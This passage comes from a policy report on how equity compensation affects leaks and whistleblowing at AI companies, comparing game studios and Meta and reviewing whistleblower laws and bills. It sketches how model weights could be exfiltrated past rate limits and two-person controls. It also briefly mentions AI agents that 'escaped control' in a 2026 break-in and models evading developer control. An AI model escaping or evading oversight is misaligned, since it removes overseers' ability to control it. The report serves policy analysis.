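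Washington thinks the leak probably caused the August fall but notes that share prices move all the time. Even if the leak caused the whole fall, investors lost slightly less than they did when Rockstar announced a delay. This makes sense, because players who have seen a blurry clip will usually still buy the game, while a delay postpones the revenue from every copy.

Game developers typically lose little money when their company's share price falls. A 6.7% fall would lose someone with $33,000 in Take-Two stock about $2,200, compared with $134,000 for an AI employee with $2 million in equity. Staff working on the most anticipated game in the world mostly kept quiet anyway, which suggests that fear of a lower share price isn't what stops leaks.

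### Activision Blizzard's separation agreements

A company can also discourage whistleblowing without using equity. In February 2023 Activision Blizzard, the publisher of Call of Duty, agreed to pay $35 million to settle two charges, according to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023). The SEC said the company had no adequate system for deciding whether investors needed to know about complaints of workplace misconduct. It also objected to separation agreements that required former employees to tell the company if the agency asked them for information.

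Those agreements also said that former employees were free to communicate with the SEC. The SEC still found that the agreements broke Rule 21F-17, its ban on impeding reports, according to the law firm Willkie (2023). A whistleblower who must tell a former employer when an investigator calls would find it hard to stay anonymous.

OpenAI's 2024 exit papers also allowed reports to agencies, but the case weakens that defence, because a sentence permitting such reports doesn't necessarily make the rest of an agreement lawful. Whistleblowers alleged a similar obstacle at OpenAI, where they said staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. But the SEC has announced no action against OpenAI, and much would depend on the wording of each company's agreements.

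Activision's notice requirement would have worked just as well on people paid entirely in cash, so it is better evidence that contracts and fear can keep people quiet than that equity does. Because the $35 million covered both charges, it isn't clear how much the company paid for the whistleblower violation. Axios' *Activision Blizzard to pay $35 million in SEC settlement* (2023) notes that the sum was nearly double an $18 million settlement with the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The company said it had already changed its separation agreements.

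Activision's share price doesn't show what investors thought of this. Microsoft had agreed to buy the company for $95 a share, so the market price mostly depended on how likely regulators were to allow the purchase.

### Frances Haugen and the leaks at Meta

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. They included research on how the company's products harmed users. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal* and the SEC, alleging that Facebook had misled investors, and testified to the Senate that October.

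Haugen had little equity that Facebook could use against her, because she had already left. She had no unvested shares to lose, and the company couldn't stop her selling the vested ones. She also told the *New York Times* that she had no money worries for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. This fits the argument that wealth and saleable shares make it easier to speak out.

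Thousands of Frances Haugen's colleagues could read many of the same documents on Facebook's internal network. They were paid in the same kind of stock, and some were surely richer than she was, but almost none of them leaked documents as she did. Haugen had joined the company to work on misinformation after losing a friend to online conspiracy theories, and that seems to explain her disclosure better than how easily she could sell her shares.

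Facebook's shares fell 4.9% on 4 October 2021, the day after Haugen revealed her identity on television. The Nasdaq index fell 2.1% that day, so the market-adjusted fall was about 2.8%. This matches the average that Bowen and colleagues found for public accusations of financial misdeeds, but the match is partly a coincidence, because Facebook's services were also down for about six hours that day. Four months later the shares fell 26% in one day, more than five times as much as after Haugen's interview, when the company reported weak growth and blamed Apple's new privacy rules for lost advertising revenue.

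More routine leaks have continued. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that everything he told staff ended up in the press. Fortune (2025) reported that a Meta executive then warned employees in a memo that they could be fired for leaking, and that the memo was also leaked. The following month Meta said it had dismissed about 20 people for sharing confidential information and expected to dismiss more (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information*).

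Twenty people is about one in 3,700 employees. The number of leakers was presumably higher, since a company can't easily trace a memo that tens of thousands of people have read. Many of the leakers must have had substantial unvested stock, so equity on Meta's scale doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Equity may not discourage such leaks much either, because a memo about internal policy rarely affects the share price. Meta's shares rose for 20 trading days in a row that January and February, while its memos and meeting recordings were appearing in the news.

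### The three industries side by side

| | AI companies | Game studios | Large listed technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | About half of median engineer pay at Anthropic | Much less, perhaps $33,000 a year per person at Take-Two | Probably around half of typical pay at Meta |
| When staff can sell | In tender offers, or after a listing and lock-up | On the market, if the owner is listed | On the market, once shares vest |
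| Contractors | Writing and grading training data | Testing games | Moderation, checking products |
| What leaks | Memos, launch plans, safety concerns, technical secrets | Footage, plots, release plans | Memos, meeting recordings, internal research |
| Who leaks it | Staff, suppliers and customers, or the company by accident | Intruders in the largest cases | Staff and contractors |
| Who wants it | Rivals, foreign states, investors, reporters, safety groups | Fans and extortionists | Reporters, regulators, investors |
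| What happens to the leaker | Dismissal, lawsuits or prosecution | Dismissal for staff, prosecution for intruders | Usually dismissal, if traced |
| Share price | No clear fall so far | Falls of 3 to 7%, at least partly reversed | 4.9% fall after Haugen's interview, which other news may explain |

Meta is the most useful comparison for AI companies because equity makes up a similar share of pay there. OpenAI's staff, unlike Meta's, can sell their shares only when the company lets them. If this control kept people quiet, OpenAI should leak less than Meta. But reporters regularly obtain OpenAI's internal messages, and most of the 16 anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected concern OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI's staff therefore don't seem to have been silenced, although they might leak even more if they could sell freely.

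The comparison with games is weaker. Rivals gain little from a clip of an unfinished game, and game leaks rarely involve safety, so a game developer has fewer reasons to contact a competitor or a regulator. Game developers also have a large audience of fans who want leaked footage, which AI engineers lack. Even if pay were identical, we would expect people in the two industries to disclose different things to different people.

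### Who released the LLaMA and Mistral weights

Model weights are the closest thing an AI company has to a game studio's finished game. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and it spread quickly.

The public doesn't know who posted the link to LLaMA's weights. It need not have been a Meta employee, since Meta had already sent the weights to many people outside the company. A developer who posts as shawwn (2023) helped spread LLaMA and said in an interview that he had downloaded it from Facebook himself. Outside researchers received no pay from Meta and had no unvested stock to forfeit, though they could have bought Meta shares.

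Meta kept sharing its models with researchers after the first Llama model leaked, and in July 2023 it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2. The leak may have embarrassed Meta, but it exposed the kind of model that the company was soon willing to give away.

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Miqu was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had shared fairly openly with customers. As a customer's employee, the leaker presumably had no Mistral equity. Mensch didn't seem very upset, and publicly suggested that whoever posted the model might credit Mistral.

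A more serious incident in April 2026 involved access to a model, not a copy of its weights. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview since its release, and Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive at another firm, estimated that thousands of people at those companies could probably use it and thought a leak was nearly inevitable.

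As of December 2026, no employee is publicly known to have released the weights of a leading closed model. The person who leaked Mistral's model, and perhaps whoever leaked LLaMA, had access to the weights but probably no equity in the company that made them. This pattern is consistent with the claim that equity discourages leaks, but it has other possible explanations. Customers and outside researchers also have weaker ties to the company than staff do, the company can't monitor their computers as closely, and companies give outsiders the models they care least about losing. Staff might have kept the weights secret even without equity.

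### Why staff have not leaked frontier weights

Very few people may be able to copy the weights of the best models. Suppose that 100 people at each of five companies have had this access for three years, which makes 1,500 person-years. Suppose that each of them is as likely to leak in a year as a Meta employee was to be dismissed for leaking in early 2025, about 0.027%. We would then expect 0.4 leaks, with a 67% chance of seeing none, so the absence of leaks would not be surprising even if equity had no effect.

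The clean record is weak evidence that the system is safe, because a fairly dangerous system could have the same record by luck. With no leaks in 1,500 person-years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2% a year, about seven times the rate of dismissals at Meta. At that rate, we would expect three leaks every three years.

Weights are also harder to copy out of a company than a document. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights, and the smallest compressed versions ran on a laptop. Companies no longer publish the size of their best models, but one with a trillion weights would be about a terabyte at one byte each. Sending that much data at 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days, while a 100-megabyte presentation would take 80 seconds. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights and requires a second person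 to authorise access. An employee acting alone would therefore have to persuade a colleague or find a way around the controls.

Leaked game footage can reach millions of people on ordinary phones, but most people couldn't use the leaked weights of a frontier model. Loading a one-terabyte model would take more than 30 high-end gaming graphics cards, each with 32 gigabytes of memory. Such a leak therefore mainly helps companies, governments and well-funded enthusiasts, at least until others produce smaller versions of the model.

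Theft of trade secrets also carries up to ten years in prison in the United States, and economic espionage up to 15. Prosecutors may find it harder to prove the necessary intent when the leaker gives the model away, but few engineers would want to rely on that defence. An employee who leaks a memo to a reporter, by contrast, can usually expect dismissal at worst. The threat of prison would deter most people from leaking a model, however much equity they held.

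A stolen copy of a model's weights may also be worth less than it seems. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a thief couldn't make money by selling access to an OpenAI model, because OpenAI could serve it more cheaply. The weights reveal the model's design but little about how the company trained it. Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for them, but that they would be worth much less if open models were only a couple of months behind. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Chinese open models have been narrowing the gap.

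This argument works best for models that are already on sale. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, since a lagging country could use a stolen copy to catch up. A government that obtained one would want to keep the theft secret, both to avoid a diplomatic row and to keep the company from improving its security. The public record would therefore miss the most valuable thefts. We can be fairly confident that no employee has put a frontier model on the internet, but much less confident that none has passed one to a state.

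Someone who wants everybody to have the technology might not care what a copy is worth. But if an equally good open model will appear within months, they would be risking prison to make the technology available only a few months sooner. They could also work for a company that publishes its weights. The people most worried about AI usually fear what strangers might do with a powerful model, so they should feel strongly that releasing one is wrong.

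Equity may also discourage leaks. An engineer with $10 million in unsold shares has one more reason to refuse a bribe, and many people at Anthropic have that much. But there are so many other obstacles to leaking model weights that the lack of such leaks is poor evidence that equity prevents them.

### What a fair count of leaks would need

A raw count of leaks makes small companies look better than large ones. If reporters published 40 leaks from Meta and ten from an AI company with 5,300 employees, Meta would appear to leak four times as much, but its rate would be 0.5 leaks per 1,000 employees, compared with 1.9 at the AI company. Headcount is also a crude measure, because a memo may reach everyone while only a few people can copy a model. The right denominator is the number of people who had access to the information, multiplied by how long they had it.

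Researchers would also have to record where each leak came from. If they counted the 2022 Grand Theft Auto VI footage as a staff leak, they would wrongly attribute a teenage hacker's theft to low equity. Accidental leaks and leaks from customers or suppliers need separate categories, as do cases like CyberLeek's, where nobody knows the source. Researchers should also count reports to regulators separately from stolen files and rumours about launch dates.

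Press coverage would distort the results even after these corrections. Reporters now follow AI companies closely, so a leaked message that would make headlines if it came from OpenAI would go unreported if it came from an accounting software firm. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking staff in confidential surveys whether they had ever shared internal information without permission. The surveys would still miss most leaks to rivals and foreign states, because few people would admit to them.

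The effect of equity would be easier to measure by comparing people at the same company. Contractors and employees on the same project may see the same secrets, but contractors have less job security and perhaps less loyalty, as well as less equity. Changes in the share price allow a cleaner test. Meta's shares fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, then rose more than sixfold by the end of 2024. Two engineers hired 14 months apart could therefore do the same job while one held unvested stock worth far more than the other's. If equity discourages leaks, the engineers with more valuable stock should have leaked less. Meta has the records to check this, but 20 dismissals are too few to reveal anything except a very large difference.

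## Can legal protection, rewards or different pay terms offset equity?

If equity keeps some insiders silent, protecting them from losses or rewarding disclosure should lead some of them to speak. Current American laws would do little for most AI insiders. They mainly protect people who report law-breaking, they don't mention equity, and early claimants under the best-known of them rarely won. A whistleblower award can replace lost shares only if the company broke a law and paid a large fine. Companies could remove part of the problem by promising in their contracts never to take back vested shares, but dismissed employees would still lose their unvested ones.

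### What existing laws protect

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. An employer that retaliates must restore the employee to the financial position they would otherwise have been in, which a court could easily read to include lost shares.

Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares, and xAI's presumably did when SpaceX listed. OpenAI is still private, but an employee might argue that the Act applies because OpenAI is a contractor of Microsoft. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the Act also covers employees of a listed company's contractors, though lower courts have read that ruling narrowly. Gitau and colleagues note that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Act, many because the employee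 worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company.

Congress closed that gap in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The act also gives employees of private companies reinstatement and double back pay if their employer punishes them for reporting a suspected securities violation to the SEC. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that reporting only to a manager doesn't qualify. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which came out of the same reform, bans companies from impeding reports to the agency. The rule can help employees who haven't spoken up yet, but it doesn't give anyone back their shares.

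Both Acts exist mainly to protect investors, so an engineer who fears that a model could help someone build a weapon would have to argue that the company had misled its shareholders about the danger. Most state laws protect only reports of law-breaking, although Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's goes further.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken. Gantt, a law student at Harvard, explains that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors, outside auditors and staff whose work doesn't directly concern those risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed the group of protected employees in late amendments.

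The danger must also come from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Gantt thinks that an employee who revealed that chatbots were contributing to users' psychotic episodes would probably not meet this standard. An OpenAI engineer who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would also have struggled to meet it. The AI agents escaped control, but nobody died, and the engineer would have needed good reason to expect far greater harm.

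SB 53 forbids retaliation for a protected disclosure and contracts that prevent one. Taking someone's shares because they made such a disclosure would probably be illegal, though the law has no rule for how a court should value the shares.

The European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with protection scheduled to begin on 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, shareholders and volunteers as well as employees, and it protects public disclosure if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. People who suffer retaliation are entitled to full compensation under national law, and this could include equity. The Act's protection applies only to reports of breaches, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may well be a breach. An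 engineer in Dublin could use these rights, but a colleague in San Francisco with an American employer and contract probably could not.

| Law | Reports it protects | Who can use it | Does it reach equity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Fraud against shareholders | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Probably |
| Dodd-Frank | Securities violations, if reported to the SEC | Staff of listed and private companies | Unclear |
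| SB 53 | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | Some safety staff in California | Probably, but not by name |
| EU AI Act | Breaches of the Act | Staff, contractors and others in the EU | Probably, depending on national law |

### Bills before Congress

The broadest proposal is the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, or weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the danger is illegal.

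Under this bill, insiders could take their concerns to a regulator, the police, Congress or somebody at the company with authority to act, but not to a journalist or a safety group. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security would probably have qualified, but the planning document he sent to outside researchers would not have. The bill applies only to an employer who pays the person making the report, so it would not protect METR's staff against OpenAI, and it would not have protected Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 as a volunteer. Gitau and colleagues want to extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

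They also want to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that these words would force a whistleblower to establish both the danger and the company's poor response, and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. This may overstate the burden, because the bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation. The employee would need a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof. But employees deciding whether to speak would still have to guess what a court would consider appropriate, and no earlier federal whistleblower law uses the phrase.

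The bill has not become law. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* describes both the Senate bill and its House companion as pending. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

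Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included weaker protections in the Great American AI Act, a draft they released in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay. It would not protect those who report a danger that broke no such law. But large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, so an employee could report a company for ignoring its plan.

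For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed at the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents this as turning the best state rules, including SB 53, into national standards. More employees would be eligible for whistleblower protection than under SB 53, but those who now qualify could lose their right to report a catastrophic danger that involves no violation.

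According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or in the House. In July the sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes rules on transparency, audits and emergency orders but no whistleblower protection. The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. None of those rules covers retaliation, so SB 53's whistleblower section might survive. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

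### Whether back pay includes equity

Both Dodd-Frank and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act provide for double back pay, but neither mentions equity. Gitau and colleagues think the AI bill would probably let an employee recover vested shares and perhaps unvested ones, but they found little case law, and courts have often called such losses speculative. A private company's shares are hard to value, although a court can use the price from a recent tender offer if there has been one.

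The 2024 case *Shah v. Skillz* added to the uncertainty. A mobile games company had dismissed an employee and refused to let him exercise his stock options. A California appeals court held that options are not wages under the state's Labor Code, though the employee could still recover damages for breach of contract. The ruling may not matter much for AI staff, because it interpreted a state law rather than the federal term "back pay", and because it concerned options, while many AI employees hold RSUs. In 2009 California's Supreme Court treated restricted stock, which is similar to RSUs, as a form of wages, but it let the employer keep shares that hadn't vested when the employee resigned. An illegally dismissed employee could argue that they would have stayed until the shares vested.

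Gitau and colleagues propose settling the question by adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay. The following example shows the effect for an engineer who earns $557,000 a year and spends one year out of work.

| | 44% of pay in equity | 57% of pay in equity |
|---|---|---|
| Cash pay for the year | $312,000 | $240,000 |
| Double back pay on cash alone | $624,000 | $479,000 |
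| Double back pay on cash and equity | $1.11 million | $1.11 million |

Even without the amendment, double back pay on cash alone roughly equals the engineer's total pay for the year. It falls far short for employees whose shares have risen in value. If the engineer earns $312,000 in cash and would have received 2,500 stock units that year, worth $250,000 when granted but $1.25 million now, doubling the cash would cover only 40% of the lost pay. Gitau and colleagues describe a remedy that covers 20 to 30% of the harm, which would be about right if the shares had risen seven- to elevenfold.

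Their wording also leaves open which share price a court should use. Doubling the value of the 2,500 units gives $500,000 at the grant price and $2.5 million at the current price. A court that chose the grant price would leave a long-serving employee badly undercompensated even after the amendment.

Sayidali and colleagues suggest another addition, a sentence expressly making it illegal to take back equity in retaliation. This would make it easier for an employee to win a case, while the amendment to back pay would set what the employee should receive after winning. Neither change mentions excluding former employees from a tender offer. The existing bill's ban on discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" might cover that, but a former employee would have to test it in court.

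The chance of winning matters as much as the size of the remedy. If *w* is the chance that an employee wins double the equity they lost, the forfeiture term in the insider's sum falls from *qE* to *q*(1 − 2*w*)*E*, ignoring delay and legal costs. Double compensation cancels the expected loss if the chance of winning is 50%, but reduces it by only a fifth if the chance is 10%. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found in 2007 that employees had won 3.6% of early Sarbanes-Oxley cases at the first stage, not counting settlements, and 6.5% on appeal to a judge.

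Several proposals by Gitau and colleagues would improve these odds. A court would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise, as California law already provides. Labour officials who found reasonable cause to suspect retaliation could also ask a court to keep the whistleblower in their job during the case. This could especially help someone with equity, because their shares would continue to vest. Under the current bill, an employee must give the Department of Labor 180 days to decide before going to court, while many stock options expire about 90 days after an employee leaves.

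Employees on visas would also be able to stay and work in the country for up to two years, with renewals while their complaint was pending. They would need credible evidence that their employer had put their immigration status at risk in retaliation.

Larger penalties might also discourage companies from retaliating. Gitau and colleagues point out that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, 10,000 times as much. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison terms of up to a year for managers who knowingly retaliate, or up to five years if the employee had reported a serious danger. The prison terms would punish managers personally, whereas shareholders would bear the fines.

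### How large a fine an award would need

SEC awards range from 10 to 30% of the money collected, so to replace $2 million in lost equity, the SEC would have to collect about $6.7 million at the highest rate or $20 million at the lowest. To replace the roughly $10 million in equity that the median Anthropic employee holds, it would have to collect $33 million to $100 million.

These figures assume that the insider is certain to lose the equity and to receive the award. If each outcome has a 10% chance instead, the required fine stays the same. If the insider sees a 50% chance of losing $2 million but only a 5% chance of an award, the fine would have to be ten times as large, or $67 million to $200 million. The award may also take years to arrive.

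Most fines that could result from an AI safety report would bring the whistleblower no award. The table shows what the awards would be if the SEC's rates applied.

| Fine | Amount | 10 to 30% of it | Does the law offer an award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $18 million penalty under Rule 21F-17 | $18 million | $1.8 million to $5.4 million | Yes |
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | No |
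| Great American AI Act draft, 30 days at the maximum | $30 million | $3 million to $9 million | No |
| Proposed retaliation fine, at a company with $5 billion in revenue | $50 million | $5 million to $15 million | No |

Legislators could add awards to the AI laws, but someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would still receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share. A government could instead pay from a public fund, based on how useful each report was. That would be hard to do fairly, because if a company fixes a model after a warning and nothing bad happens, officials can't easily tell whether the whistleblower prevented a disaster or raised a false alarm.

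### Whether rewards work

Rewards seem to increase reports of fraud, and some of the best evidence comes from the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

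The accounting researchers Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos partly avoided this problem by comparing parts of the United States where court decisions had made such rewards easier or harder to obtain. In 2021 they reported that stronger incentives led to more whistleblower lawsuits, and they found no sign that the extra cases were weaker.

In a 2020 laboratory experiment by the economists Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, participants could report a manager who broke the rules at the public's expense. Financial rewards made them considerably more likely to report. Rewards might weaken moral motives by making a brave act look as if it was done for money, but in this experiment they didn't noticeably weaken the influence of other people's approval or disapproval.

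The legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel reached a less favourable result in 2010, when they asked American employees how they would respond to imaginary misconduct. Money mattered most to people who weren't very troubled by the misconduct. For people who thought it seriously wrong, a reward added little, and a small one could put them off reporting. If AI insiders react in the same way, a $100,000 award for reporting a model that might kill thousands of people could be worse than no award. It would replace only 5% of a $2 million loss, and critics could say that the whistleblower did it for the money. The sums in these studies were tiny or imaginary, so the results don't show how someone with $10 million in shares would respond to a $10 million award.

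False reports are a more practical worry. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. A new AI regulator with a few dozen technical experts could waste much of their time on weak reports.

Legal protection can attract false reports even without a reward. In 2020 Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider published an experiment in which participants played managers, employees and prosecutors. When protection was easy to get, employees made more true reports but also more false ones, since reporting made unproductive employees harder to dismiss. Prosecutors then investigated less readily, which weakened the deterrent to misconduct. Requiring stronger evidence reduced these problems.

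This result bears on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which requires only a reasonable belief. An engineer who expects to be dismissed for poor work and has $2.5 million in unvested shares would have a strong reason to claim a safety concern, particularly if the law presumed that a dismissal within 90 days of the report was retaliation. But AI safety reports often depend on incomplete evidence, and requiring proof would exclude many honest ones. A regulator could limit the abuse by asking for specific facts, such as dates, test results and the names of people who had seen them, without requiring proof that the danger was real.

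### Changes to pay terms

Companies could reduce the threat to employees' equity without waiting for Congress. The simplest change would be to state in the equity contract that employees keep their vested shares whatever they say about the company. OpenAI promised as much after the dispute over its 2024 exit agreements. But a promise in a memo is weaker than a contract term, because a later chief executive may not feel bound by it and an employee may struggle to enforce it.

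Suppose an engineer has $2 million in vested shares and $2.5 million in unvested ones, and sees a 20% chance that the company will respond to a disclosure by taking everything it can. The next table shows how each change affects the expected loss of equity. The last three rows assume the company has given up its power over vested shares.

| Rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The company can take all the shares | $900,000 |
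| The company can take only unvested shares | $500,000 |
| The law compensates for lost unvested shares, 10% chance of winning | $450,000 |
| The law pays double, 10% chance of winning | $400,000 |
| The law pays double, 50% chance of winning | $0 |

The contract term reduces the engineer's expected loss by $400,000 without a lawsuit. If employees rarely win their cases, even a law that pays double reduces the expected loss by only $100,000. But a promise about vested shares doesn't help a new employee who has none.

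Companies could reduce the amount of unvested equity employees hold by replacing four-year grants with one-year grants. A dismissed engineer would then lose at most one year of equity. Employees might not welcome this, since a four-year grant lets them gain more if the share price rises. Companies would also lose one of their main defences against poaching.

Guaranteed access to tender offers would help people who have left a private company. At OpenAI, current staff still have priority if too many people want to sell. Suppose investors will buy $1 billion of shares, current staff want to sell $900 million and former staff want to sell $400 million. Former staff can then sell only a quarter of what they want, whereas equal treatment would let everyone sell about 77%. That change would shift more than $200 million in sales from current to former staff, so current staff may resist it.

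The guarantee would also need to bar the company from excluding individuals. A critic who can sell on the same terms as everyone else no longer depends on the company's goodwill, even if they must wait for the next sale. Anthropic's staff won't need such a guarantee once their lock-up ends.

Legal defence grants help with legal costs but don't replace lost equity. An employee with $2 million in shares that they can't sell may be unable to pay a lawyer, and a contested employment case can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers defence grants to whistleblowers and puts insiders in touch with lawyers, many of whom work for free. A grant makes a threatened lawsuit less frightening, and it can make a legal remedy worth more by improving the employee's chance of winning. Unlike an award, it can reach an insider before the case is over and doesn't require the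 company to have broken a law.

Advice may be even more useful before a disclosure. The Initiative also runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The answers can help insiders judge whether a concern is well founded and serious enough to justify risking their shares.

### Employers' objections

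Employers can fairly object that wider protection would let employees share company secrets with more people. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee could give information to any member of Congress, including those with no experience handling technical secrets. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debates, so a company could do little if a member read out its training methods there. A secure office with technical staff would be a safer recipient.

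Since 2016, American law has given people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But the immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, which the new bill is meant to protect. The bill protects only a "lawful act" and doesn't mention trade secrets, so a company could argue that a report containing them was unlawful. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of dangers that the bill covers. This would assure employees that they could include the evidence and employers that it had to stay confidential.

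Going public is much harder to reconcile with secrecy. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation. This protection would cover trade secrets but not classified information. Employers would worry especially about the last condition, because almost any distrustful employee could claim to meet it. A narrower rule could protect the disclosure of facts about a danger, such as a model's failure on a safety test, but not of technical details that the public doesn't need, such as how to build the model.

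Companies also have a good reason to want some power over equity. Few people would think an engineer who steals model weights for a rival should keep millions of dollars in shares. The difficulty is who decides when someone forfeits their equity. OpenAI's 2023 equity agreement left that decision to the company. A contract could instead allow forfeiture only after a court finds that the person stole trade secrets. The judgment might take years, but the company could ask the court to freeze the shares in the meantime.
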